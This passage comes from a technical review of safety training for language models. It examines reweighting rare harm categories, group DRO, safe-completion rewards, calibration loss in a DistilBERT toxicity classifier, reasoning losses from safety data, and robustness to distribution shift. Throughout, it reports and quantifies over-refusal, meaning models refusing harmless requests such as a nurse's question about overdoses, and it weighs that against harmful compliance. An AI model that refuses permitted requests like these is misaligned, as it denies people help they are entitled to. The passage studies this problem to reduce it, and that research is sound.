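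The Manacá and DataRx experiments vary the total share of safety data, not the weight of a rare category. In the running case, full inverse-frequency weighting raises self-harm from 0.5% to 5% of the total weight, a much smaller change to the whole mix than in those experiments. It might hardly affect most harmless requests but could greatly increase refusals of those that resemble self-harm requests. A general over-refusal test with only a few such prompts could miss that increase.

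### When is the extra safety worth it?

Even a small increase in the false refusal rate can affect many people, because harmless requests that resemble violations may be far more common than violations. Suppose that out of a million prompts, 1,000 violate a rare clause and another 20,000 are harmless but resemble violations. If reweighting raises the refusal rate from 80% to 95% for the violations and from 5% to 10% for the harmless prompts that resemble them, the model refuses 150 more violations but also 1,000 more harmless prompts.

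| Per million prompts | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Violations refused | 800 | 950 |
| Violations answered | 200 | 50 |
| Borderline-safe prompts refused | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Refusals that are correct | 44% | 32% |

The model catches 150 more violations and blocks 1,000 more harmless requests, or about 6.7 harmless requests for each extra violation caught. The change is worthwhile only if answering a violation does at least 6.7 times as much harm as refusing a harmless request. Giving detailed help with a biological weapon could do thousands of times as much harm as a needless refusal, or more, but quoting a few lines too many of a song could easily do less than 6.7 times as much.

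Refusals don't always prevent harm. If only one in ten of the refused users would otherwise have caused harm, the required ratio rises to 67. The ratio also rises when violations are rarer. With 50 violations per million instead of 1,000 and the same number of borderline-safe prompts, the model would block about 133 harmless requests for each extra violation it caught. Raising the refusal rate on the other 979,000 prompts from 0.1% to 0.2% would block almost 1,000 more.

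Self-harm is a difficult case because giving someone instructions could lead to their death, but a flat refusal could also seriously hurt someone who is looking for support or trying to help a friend. A high severity score for the category therefore doesn't justify refusing more of every kind of request in it.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), suggests a simple way to compare the two costs:

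$$\lambda \times (\text{rate of harmful answers}) + (1-\lambda) \times (\text{rate of over-refusal})$$

A lower score is better. With $\lambda = 0.5$, reweighting lowers the score in the example from 12.5% to 7.5%. The researchers recommend a $\lambda$ of 0.7 to 0.9 for uses such as healthcare, finance and children's products, 0.5 for general use, and 0.3 to 0.5 for coding and creative tools.

This score makes a strong implicit assumption because it uses rates and ignores how common each kind of prompt is. In the example, one percentage point is 10 violations or 200 harmless requests, so $\lambda = 0.5$ weights each violation 20 times as heavily as a false refusal, and $\lambda = 0.8$ weights it 80 times as heavily. Those values may be reasonable, but a developer should choose them deliberately. The advice for healthcare is also debatable, since patients may be harmed more than most users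 when a model refuses a harmless question.

### Adding harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

One remedy is to add borderline-safe examples with full answers, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

Xue and colleagues found that 248 such examples, made from the harmless parts of their harmful training prompts, prevented over-refusal far better than about 22,000 general instructions. The uncensored Llama model refused an average of 29% of harmless prompts across five tests when trained with the matched examples, compared with 90% with the general instructions. The model was slightly less safe with the matched examples. An average of 4.4% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 0.5% with the general instructions and 83% before training.

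The gap between 90% and 29% probably overstates the benefit. The model trained with general instructions refused 96% of ordinary school maths problems, which suggests the general data had too little influence in that run. Lu and colleagues drew 20,000 examples from the same general dataset, and their Llama model still answered 79% of XSTest's harmless prompts. In Xue and colleagues' table, the Llama model refused more harmless prompts after training than before on all five tests, although they write that their method brings refusals below the original level.

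Over-refusal seems to depend on how closely the examples match. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with looser paraphrases, refusals on a set of general user requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 8% to about 4%.

This may explain why Lu and colleagues got much less from a similar remedy. They added 250 borderline-safe examples from XSTest, which were not written to match the harmful prompts in their training data. They had more success with a separate stage before safety training, which taught the model to represent harmful and borderline-safe prompts differently in its middle layers. This stage used the same 250 prompts and 500 harmful ones, and it reduced the gradient similarity between the two kinds of prompt. The table shows average results on four tests of borderline-safe prompts that they did not use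 in training, and on five tests of harmful ones.

| Model | Training | Borderline-safe prompts answered (%) | Safe responses to harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard safety training | 78 | 72 |
| | With 250 borderline-safe examples | 78 | 77 |
| | With the separate stage | 88 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard safety training | 72 | 95 |
| | With 250 borderline-safe examples | 78 | 95 |
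| | With the separate stage | 88 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard safety training | 82 | 93 |
| | With 250 borderline-safe examples | 82 | 91 |
| | With the separate stage | 92 | 91 |

Larger and more varied sets of borderline-safe examples can also help without a separate stage. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write about 15,000 training examples across the 44 harm categories from SORRY-Bench. One model tried to write harmless prompts that looked dangerous, a second judged whether they were actually harmless, and the process kept only prompts that at least one of several other models refused. The responses distinguish the safe reading of a request from the unsafe one, answer the safe reading in detail, and explain what to be careful about.

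The researchers mixed 1,300 of these examples, about 30 per category if spread evenly, with 12,000 general ones. On a hard set of borderline-safe prompts from another benchmark, flat refusals fell from 47% to 23% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 55% to 35% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On the researchers' own test, they fell from 34% for Qwen and 43% for Llama to about 1%. The other benchmark is the better guide because the prompts in the researchers' test came from the same process as the training data. Safety on four sets of harmful prompts stayed the same or improved slightly.

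Besides reducing over-refusal, the FalseReject examples made models safer when their other training data taught them reasoning but little about safety. Trained on reasoning data alone, the Llama model responded safely to 17% to 38% of harmful prompts, depending on the test. With the FalseReject examples added, it responded safely to at least 97%, even though all the added prompts were harmless. The answers in the examples explain what would make each request unsafe, which may have taught the model to recognize harmful ones.

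López-Ávila and colleagues ran the clearest test within a single category. They paired harmful political prompts, which ask for manipulation, with harmless requests on the same topic. They added the model's own answers to the harmless prompts to the training data and, on these examples, penalized the model for moving away from its original predictions. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts cut over-refusal on new harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusals of the matching harmful prompts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

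In the per-million example, this trade would let through about 42 more violations and about 5,800 more harmless requests, or about 138 harmless requests for each extra violation. That is a good trade for most rules, but perhaps not for rules against the most dangerous violations.

The source of the answers also affected over-refusal. When the researchers added 5,000 general harmless examples with answers from another model, the over-refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2%. Replacing those answers with the model's own, after checking that they weren't refusals, cut the rate to 5.2% but modestly increased unsafe responses. All of these results come from one topic, mainly one model, and a single random seed.

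A developer who uses group DRO could also make borderline-safe prompts a separate category. If extra weight on self-harm made the model refuse these prompts, their loss would rise and group DRO would give them more weight. This would automatically balance over-refusal against unsafe compliance. The developer would need enough borderline-safe examples to measure their loss, however, and none of these papers tests this approach.

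### Giving some harmful examples less weight

Loss reweighting can also reduce over-refusal if it lowers the weight of harmful examples that closely resemble harmless ones. The 2025 paper that proposed the $\lambda$ score does this. Zhang and colleagues first average a model's internal activity over 1,000 borderline-safe prompts. For each harmful example $i$ in a batch, they calculate its cosine similarity to that average, $c_i$, which measures how closely the two patterns point in the same direction. The weights are then

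$$w_i = \frac{e^{-c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-c_j/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how much they vary. If one example has a similarity of 0.9 and another 0.5, the first gets 14% of the second's weight at $T = 0.2$ and 67% at $T = 1$. The training itself changes how the model represents harmful answers, so that it no longer produces them.

The table compares this method with circuit breaking, an earlier defence that also changes the model's internal representations. Both rates are averages over several tests.

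| Model | Version | Successful attacks (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 13.7 | 40.3 |
| | Circuit breaking | 7.5 | 45.2 |
| | New method | 8.6 | 25.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 46.1 | 13.5 |
| | Circuit breaking | 9.3 | 37.5 |
| | New method | 12.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 18.1 | 15.1 |
| | Circuit breaking | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| | New method | 17.1 | 14.8 |

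On Llama and Mistral, the new method caused much less over-refusal than circuit breaking but was slightly less safe. On Qwen, neither method had much effect. The improvement may not be due entirely to the weights, because the method also places the start of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, to teach the model to refuse with more context. One of the three over-refusal tests also comes from the same benchmark as the 1,000 borderline-safe prompts.

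These weights could work against the ones that help rare categories. This method would tend to lower the weight of harmful self-harm prompts, which may look a lot like messages from people seeking support. If a developer gave the category a weight of 10 and then multiplied an example's weight by 0.14 for its similarity to harmless prompts, the result would be 1.4. That might be sensible for ambiguous examples, but the model would get less training on the cases where it needs to learn a fine distinction. Adding matched harmless examples avoids this problem.

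### Replacing refusals with safe completions

A false alarm does less harm if the model responds with something useful. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a training method that is based on the content of the response instead of whether the model correctly refused. It teaches the model to answer fully when that is safe, to give general information when details would be dangerous, and otherwise to decline and suggest an alternative. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.

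During reinforcement learning, one model scores how safe a response is, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that offers a good alternative might score 1 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.5. Dangerous instructions score 0 for safety, so their reward is 0 however helpful they are. But a helpful answer with a minor violation might score 0.7 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.63, which beats the good refusal. In categories where even a little detail is dangerous, the method depends on giving minor violations low enough safety scores. Such scores also account for severity without giving a category's examples more weight.

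OpenAI compared the method with refusal training using two otherwise identical versions of a model. The method produced safe responses more often on prompts with unclear intent, and was about as safe as refusal training on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

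Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful on 53% of prompts and less helpful on 30%. The helpfulness comparison is only indirect evidence about over-refusal, since a model that refused many harmless requests would do badly on it.

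The method also changes what extra weight does to a rare category. If the 50 self-harm examples contain supportive replies with useful information, a weight of 10 makes such replies more likely, rather than flat refusals. In the per-million example, the 1,000 extra people affected might get a partial answer and a crisis number they didn't need, which is usually better than no answer. Partial answers help less under some rules. If the rule bans reproducing a whole song, for example, a summary may be useless to someone who has permission to print the lyrics.

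## What do these methods cost in accuracy, calibration and general capability?

In a test on toxic comments, loss reweighting and group DRO both made a classifier slightly less accurate overall and made its predicted probabilities much less reliable. Safety training can weaken a language model's reasoning and instruction following, sometimes badly, but no study seems to have measured how much upweighting rare categories adds to this decline.

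### One toxicity classifier, trained three ways

The toxicity test comes from *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026). Surana took 200,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments on news articles, then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 of them and tested it on another 20,000. About 8% of the comments were toxic. Hateful comments often name the people they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat any mention of Muslims or gay people as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless comments.

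To counter this, Surana grouped the comments by the first identity they mention and by whether they are toxic. For example, harmless and toxic comments that mention Muslims formed separate groups. The reweighted classifier used inverse-frequency weights capped at 50. Without the cap, toxic and harmless comments would carry equal total weight for every identity, so mentioning an identity would no longer predict toxicity.

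The main measure, AUC, is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Surana also used two narrower versions that compare comments about an identity with "background" comments, which mention no identity. One version is low if the classifier mistakes harmless comments about the identity for toxic ones, and the other is low if it misses toxic comments about the identity. The table gives both for comments that mention white people.

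| Measure | Average-loss training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| AUC, harmless comments about white people and toxic background comments | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| AUC, toxic comments about white people and harmless background comments | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |

Both methods ranked harmless comments better for all eight identities in the test, but ranked toxic comments worse for all four identities with enough toxic comments to measure. Neither got better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same identity, which means much of the improvement came from accepting more missed toxicity in exchange for fewer false alarms. At the usual threshold of 50%, the error rate for comments about white people stayed about 20 percentage points above the background rate with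 all three kinds of training.

### What happened to the probabilities

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's stated probabilities and how often it is right. If it gives 100 comments a 70% probability of being toxic, about 70 of them should be toxic. To measure this, Surana sorted the predictions into 15 bins by probability and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{stated}_b - \text{actual}_b\bigr|$$

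where $n_b$ of the $n$ comments fall in bin $b$, and the other two terms are the average stated probability and the actual rate in that bin. Group DRO's probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point for average-loss training.

Some distortion is expected because, as with refusals, giving toxic examples a weight of $w$ multiplies the classifier's learned odds of toxicity by $w$. With a weight of 10, a comment that has a 10% chance of being toxic gets a score of 53%. If that were the only effect, a developer could divide the odds by 10 to recover the right probability. This is harder with group DRO because the weights change throughout training, so there is no single number to divide by.

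However, the reweighted classifier's average score for harmless comments about white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, even though a few scores rose almost to 1. For example, the score for a comment about how often the police shoot white and black people rose from 0.68 to 0.99. The table shows how many harmless comments each classifier scored as toxic with over 99% confidence.

| Identity mentioned | Average-loss training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
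|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Muslim | 0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Gay or lesbian | 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

Each of these percentages represents only two to seven comments. Across the three identities, though, the total is about 16 of 480 comments for reweighting and 11 for group DRO, compared with none for average-loss training, so the choice of test comments is unlikely to explain the difference. These mistakes matter most on a site that automatically removes comments with very high scores.

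Average-loss training was also unevenly calibrated across groups, which the overall figure did not show. Its calibration error was 0.010 on background comments and 0.087 on comments about white people. Reweighting raised the error on comments about white people to about 0.26. Group DRO nearly closed the gap in calibration error between comments about identity groups and background comments, but mainly by raising the background error to 0.118.

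Small samples inflate measured calibration error. The test had only 83 comments about Jewish people, and a perfectly calibrated classifier that spread them evenly over 15 bins would show an error of about 0.13 by chance alone. The effect is weaker when most scores are near zero, as they were here. With the 276 comments about white people, chance would contribute only about 0.07, which is too little to explain the result for that group under reweighting.

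### Can a developer repair the scores afterwards?

Many moderation systems pass uncertain cases to people, which only works if the classifier's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. When Surana used average-loss training and set aside the 30% of comments with the least confident predictions, the error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The improvement was smaller with reweighting. With group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as Surana set more aside. For comments about white people, at least 14% of the remaining predictions were wrong with all three kinds of training, however many comments Surana set aside.

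Temperature scaling, a common way to correct calibration, divides the log-odds of each score by a constant. Surana searched for the best constant and got 1 for all three classifiers, which leaves the scores unchanged. Temperature scaling moves all scores toward 0.5 or all away from it, so it can't lower every score or correct the scores for only one identity. Also adding a constant to the log-odds might have helped group DRO, but Surana doesn't report trying it.

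Using a separate threshold for each identity did little to improve the average-loss classifier. It narrowed the gap in error rates for comments about white people by 0.2 percentage points but widened the gap for comments about Muslims by 1.9 points. Thresholds would be even less useful for the new high-confidence mistakes, because a threshold can't separate a harmless comment with a score of 0.99 from a toxic one with the same score.

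The group DRO results may reflect this set-up more than the method. Background comments ended up with 83% of the group weight, not far below their 91% share of the test comments, probably because Surana updated the weights after each batch of 16 comments. Nearly every batch contained background comments, so their weight could grow at almost every step, while a rare group's weight could grow only when one of its comments was in the batch. The original algorithm avoids this by sampling each group with equal probability. The experiment also used only one small model, and Surana's confidence intervals account for the choice of test comments but not for variation between training runs.

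### How can safety training weaken a language model?

A chatbot can lose general ability when safety examples replace other training data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) attributes a fall in task performance mainly to keeping the total number of fine-tuning examples fixed. Similarly, Menezes and colleagues nearly doubled over-refusal when they added refusals without adding general data.

Balancing the safety categories doesn't have to reduce the weight on general data. Suppose a developer mixes the 10,000 safety examples from the running case with 90,000 general ones. If safety data keeps its 10% share, raising self-harm from 0.5% to 5% of the safety weight takes weight only from other safety categories. General data is more likely to lose weight if group DRO can move weight across the whole mix. If the 50 self-harm examples reached half the total weight, all the other safety and general examples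 would share the other half.

Safety training can also move the model's parameters in a direction that worsens performance on other tasks. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the same kind of gradient calculation that Lu and colleagues applied to refusals. If $g_s$ is the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ is the gradient of the reasoning loss, a safety step of size $\eta$ changes the reasoning loss by about $-\eta\, g_r \cdot g_s$, so the reasoning loss rises when the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. For example, with $g_r = (1, 0)$, $g_s = (-0.3, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it rises by about 0.03. If the safety loss is multiplied by 10, it rises by about 0.3.

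The approximation omits a change that grows with the square of the step size. This change is about 100 times as large for one step that is ten times as long, but only about ten times as large in total for ten ordinary steps. This is another reason to prefer upsampling to large loss weights, although optimizers such as Adam reduce the difference.

Conflicting gradients are only one possible cause. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists the choice of data, poorly judged refusals and training settings.

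A model may also drift from its original behaviour when it is trained on responses it would be unlikely to write itself. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on safety data written by a DeepSeek model of about the same size. Its average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, compared with 0.5 points when the Qwen model had written the safety data itself. Heavily repeating 50 responses written by another model could cause the same kind of drift.

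### How much do models lose?

The estimates range from no loss at all to half of a model's reasoning score, depending mostly on how the safety responses are written.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests. In one version, every response had the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. This cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8% but roughly halved the average score on three maths and science tests. Training on responses with long, varied reasoning lowered the scores less, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

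Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found much smaller losses when they trained four models on 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones. When the training responses reasoned explicitly about safety, average maths and coding scores changed by −0.9 to +2.1 points, while the rate of successful attacks fell from 52–63% to 7–15%. Training on fixed refusals with no reasoning caused large losses in two of the four models.

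Those losses were uneven across coding and maths. One model's coding score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its maths scores barely changed. Another model's score on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, while its coding score rose slightly. The models may have stopped writing out their reasoning on some kinds of prompt, which would be easier to reverse than a real loss of ability.

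Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 safety examples and measured instruction following with IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. Fine-tuning lowered the model's IFEval score by 10 points, and direct preference optimization lowered it by 26. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by only 1 and 5 points respectively, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have missed most of the decline.

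| Model | Safety training | Ability measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Fixed short reasoning and refusals | Maths and science | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B | Long reasoning | Maths and science | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Fixed refusals, no reasoning | Maths and coding | 80.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning about safety | Maths and coding | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on safe responses | Instruction following | 67.3 | 57.1 |
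| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct preference optimization | Instruction following | 67.3 | 41.2 |

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of safety-training five models on prompts from the same source. Before safety training, the models averaged 68.3 on maths, science and coding. The average fell to 63.8 when they copied responses from a larger model, and to 64.8 when each copied safe responses it had written earlier. In the third method, each model wrote new responses during training, and a frozen copy of the model, which also saw an instruction about how to handle the prompt, supplied better probabilities for each token. This method kept the average at 67.9 and gave the best overall safety score, but it didn't help everywhere. One model refused 21% of harmless prompts on one test, up from none before safety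 training.

These results all measure losses from adding safety data. None of the studies changed the weight of one safety category while keeping everything else the same. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that reasoning was stable across different amounts of safety data, which suggests that a moderate increase in weight would do little harm. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* used group DRO and kept task accuracy almost unchanged, but its groups were not harm categories. Giving one category 5% of the safety weight instead of 0.5% should therefore cause much smaller losses than the worst ones in the table. A category made up of identical refusals might be an exception, because extra weight would strengthen the kind of training that did the most damage.

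### How can a developer limit the loss?

A cap on the weights limits how far they can distort predicted probabilities. In the odds calculation, a cap of 5 keeps the prediction for a true probability of 1% from rising above 4.8%, while Surana's cap of 50 would let it reach 34%. For group DRO, mixing the average and worst-case objectives guarantees every category some weight, including general data if it is one of the categories.

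Adding general data is a less reliable remedy. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 general examples to preference training, the Llama model's instruction-following score recovered from 41.2 to 64.5. But its safety score on a test of harmful requests fell from 97.7 to 57.3, barely above the 56.6 it had before safety training.

Gradient projection, which removes the part of each safety update that would affect a small set of general examples, was more successful. The resulting model scored 63.8 on instruction following and 85.9 on safety. The method needed at most a few hundred general examples, and in a separate fine-tuning test it took about 60% longer than ordinary safety training.

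*SAVeR²* uses a similar projection, but only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict. In the earlier example, it would change the safety gradient from $(-0.3, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, which no longer raises the reasoning loss. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 93.1% on maths problems, and 90.6% without the projection. The same model's coding score still fell from 39.8% before safety training to 33.7%, although the paper describes the method as effectively eliminating the loss of reasoning ability. On a 671-billion-parameter model, a knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

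Another option is to restrict which changes the model can make. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that a rank of 1 was enough to make reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while keeping reasoning scores close to those of the original models. Their training data contained only refusals, so twenty categories that need different kinds of response might require a higher rank.

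LoRA also didn't preserve instruction following. Sun, Zhang and colleagues got similar results, with LoRA scoring lower on instruction following than full training in five of six comparisons.

### Penalizing drift on harmless prompts

A more targeted remedy penalizes the model for changing its behaviour on harmless prompts, while leaving it free to change on harmful ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, add such a penalty to reinforcement learning. For each harmless prompt $x$, training maximizes

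$$J(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $J$ is the usual objective, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before safety training and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and is zero if they are the same.

Suppose the original model refuses a harmless prompt 1% of the time. Counting only whether the model refuses, a rise to 2% gives a divergence of about 0.004, while a rise to 9%, which a weight of 10 could cause, gives about 0.12. The penalty therefore has little effect on small changes but strongly discourages the kind of shift that heavy weights can produce.

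On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the penalty raised over-refusal from 1.2% to 6.6% and lowered the average reasoning score from 80.6 to 79.9. The change in over-refusal is more convincing, since the drop in reasoning could easily be chance. It isn't clear whether the penalty made the model any less safe, because it isn't clear how this test averages safety errors. The paper's main results include over-refusal in the average, but one version in this test has an over-refusal rate of 14.4% and an average error of only 2.4%. If over-refusal made up a quarter of the average, it alone would contribute 3.6 points.

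Lee and colleagues also tested a penalty on harmless prompts, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. The penalty raised the average reasoning score from 44.0 to 45.5, slightly above the model's 45.0 before safety training. It also lowered the average rate of harmful answers and over-refusals from 29.7% to 26.4%.

For the developer with 50 self-harm examples, a penalty based only on harmless maths and coding questions might not stop the model from refusing a nurse's question about overdoses. The penalty also preserves the original model's mistakes. If that model already refused the nurse's question, the developer would need to add a training example with a good answer and leave the question out of the penalty.

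## Do the improvements hold under distribution shift?

The improvements should hold if users send the same kinds of request in new proportions, as long as the model has learned the rare category and not just memorized its examples. Group DRO guarantees much less if they phrase their requests differently, and nothing if the developer adds a clause or a customer fine-tunes the model. Newer methods try to cover some of these other shifts. Two of them have made models safer on new tests or after fine-tuning, but neither paper reports results by safety category.

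### When the mix of requests changes

A low loss in the worst category limits the average loss under every mix of the same categories, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. In a hypothetical example, average-loss training gives losses of 0.1 on fraud, 0.2 on privacy and 1.5 on self-harm, while group DRO gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so a change in the mix could raise the average loss to as much as 1.5 for the first model but only 0.5 for the second.

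| Shares of fraud, privacy and self-harm | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9.5%, 0.5% (as in training) | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5%, 15%, 80% | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Group DRO's loss never rises above 0.5, but average-loss training does better when the mix of requests stays close to the training data. If all the other requests concern fraud, self-harm has to exceed 23% of requests before group DRO has the lower average loss. A general chatbot is unlikely to receive that large a share, though a model on a mental-health charity's website might. The 0.5 limit also matters for individual users, because someone who writes only about self-harm faces a loss of 1.5 under average-loss training and 0.5 under group DRO, whatever everyone else asks.

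Fixed weights come with a weaker guarantee. If category $g$ has a share $v_g$ of the total weight, and losses can't be negative, then

$$L_g \le \frac{L_w}{v_g}$$

where $L_w$ is the weighted average loss. Suppose $L_w$ is 0.1. In the running case of 20 categories, average-loss training gives self-harm 0.5% of the weight, so its loss could be as high as 20. Equal weights lower that limit to 2. With group DRO, a worst-category loss of 0.1 is itself the limit. A real model would normally come nowhere near 20, but nothing in the average rules it out.

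### When the requests themselves change

The guarantee fails when the content of a category changes, because the category's loss is an average over different kinds of request. Suppose 90% of self-harm requests use plain language and have a loss of 0.3, while 10% use slang and have a loss of 2.3. The category's loss is then 0.5. If slang spreads to 60% of these requests, the loss rises to 1.5, even though self-harm requests are no more common than before. The same could happen if more people write in Swahili or mention self-harm only after a long conversation about something else.

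A developer who expected this shift could make slang a separate category, which would turn the change in content into a change in proportions. But only about five of the 50 self-harm examples would contain slang, and no list of categories can cover wording that nobody has used yet.

WILDS, a 2021 benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, includes some tests where the mix of known groups changes and others where the data comes from new sources, such as hospitals that supplied no training images. Most of the evidence for group DRO comes from photographs, sentence pairs and toxic comments, where every group tested also appears in the training data, so it shows little about how the method handles new content.

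Even for familiar requests, the guarantee applies to the average loss over all the requests a category could contain, which the developer can't observe directly. Group DRO measures the average over only 50 training examples. If the model has memorized them, its loss on new self-harm requests might be 1.5 when the training loss is 0.5. At the charity, where 80% of requests concern self-harm, the group DRO model would then have a loss of 1.30, slightly worse than the 1.24 from average-loss training. The smallest group of bird photographs showed this kind of gap between training examples and new ones.

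### Methods that allow for other shifts

Several newer methods account for more than a change in proportions. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) trains for the worst-case preference data within a set distance of the original data. *TPO* separates changes in groups, prompts and preferences. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) makes safe behaviour less sensitive to small changes in a model's parameters. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) prepares a model for later fine-tuning.

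| Work | Change that training allows for | Main tests of robustness | Safety tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Preference data near the original | New mixes of emotions, new measures of quality | No |
| *TPO* | Group proportions, prompts, preferences | Each change alone and all together, on emotion data | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Small changes to safety-related parameters | Four other safety datasets, wrong labels | Yes |
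| Sabbaghi and colleagues | Moderate drift in the model's responses | Three kinds of later fine-tuning | Yes |

Xu and colleagues adapt direct preference optimization and don't use groups. What their method covers depends on how they measure the distance between two sets of preference data. One version uses the KL divergence and can change only how often each existing pair appears. It gives pair $i$ a weight of

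$$w_i \propto e^{\ell_i/\tau}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the pair's loss and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight more. Three pairs with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 get 10%, 15% and 75% of the weight when $\tau$ is 0.5. This works like group DRO with every pair in a group of its own. Nobody has to label categories, but mislabelled pairs also get extra weight, and no amount of reweighting produces wording that is missing from the data.

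The other version uses the Wasserstein distance, which allows small changes to the pairs themselves. In practice, it adds a penalty that grows with the loss's sensitivity to such changes. Slang that the model represents much like plain language might be close enough to benefit, but a Swahili request may well be too different.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained small models on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the test towards anger. Ordinary training did best when the test matched the training preferences but got much worse as the test shifted, while both robust versions of it stayed fairly stable. In another experiment, they trained on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tested on five measures, three of which were not used in training. Both robust versions beat ordinary training on all five.

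Results on general benchmarks were more mixed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the maths score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered a multi-step reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. None of these experiments measured harmful replies, so they show that robust training can help when preferences change, but not that it makes a model safer.

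### Three kinds of change at once

*TPO* starts from the same limitation, that group DRO keeps the content of each group fixed. TPO also lets the proportions of the groups change, but only up to a limit. If the limit is 10 percentage points, self-harm can rise from 0.5% to at most 10.5% of the data, whereas ordinary group DRO lets it rise to 100%. To account for changed prompts, TPO slightly shifts each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains on the result.

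For changed preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels could flip. If $m$ is the model's margin in favour of the preferred answer, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho\max(m, 0)$$

In ordinary preference training, a larger margin always lowers the loss. With this penalty, the best margin is $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or about 2.9 when $\rho$ is 0.05. At that margin, the model assigns a 95% probability to the preferred answer being better, and greater confidence would increase the loss.

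*TPO* reports tests of each part of its method on emotion data, clustered by similarity into six groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for a small Qwen model. The version with only group weights is equivalent to group robust preference optimization.

| Training | No shift | Proportions | Wording | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | 77.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
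| Group weights only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| Prompt changes only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
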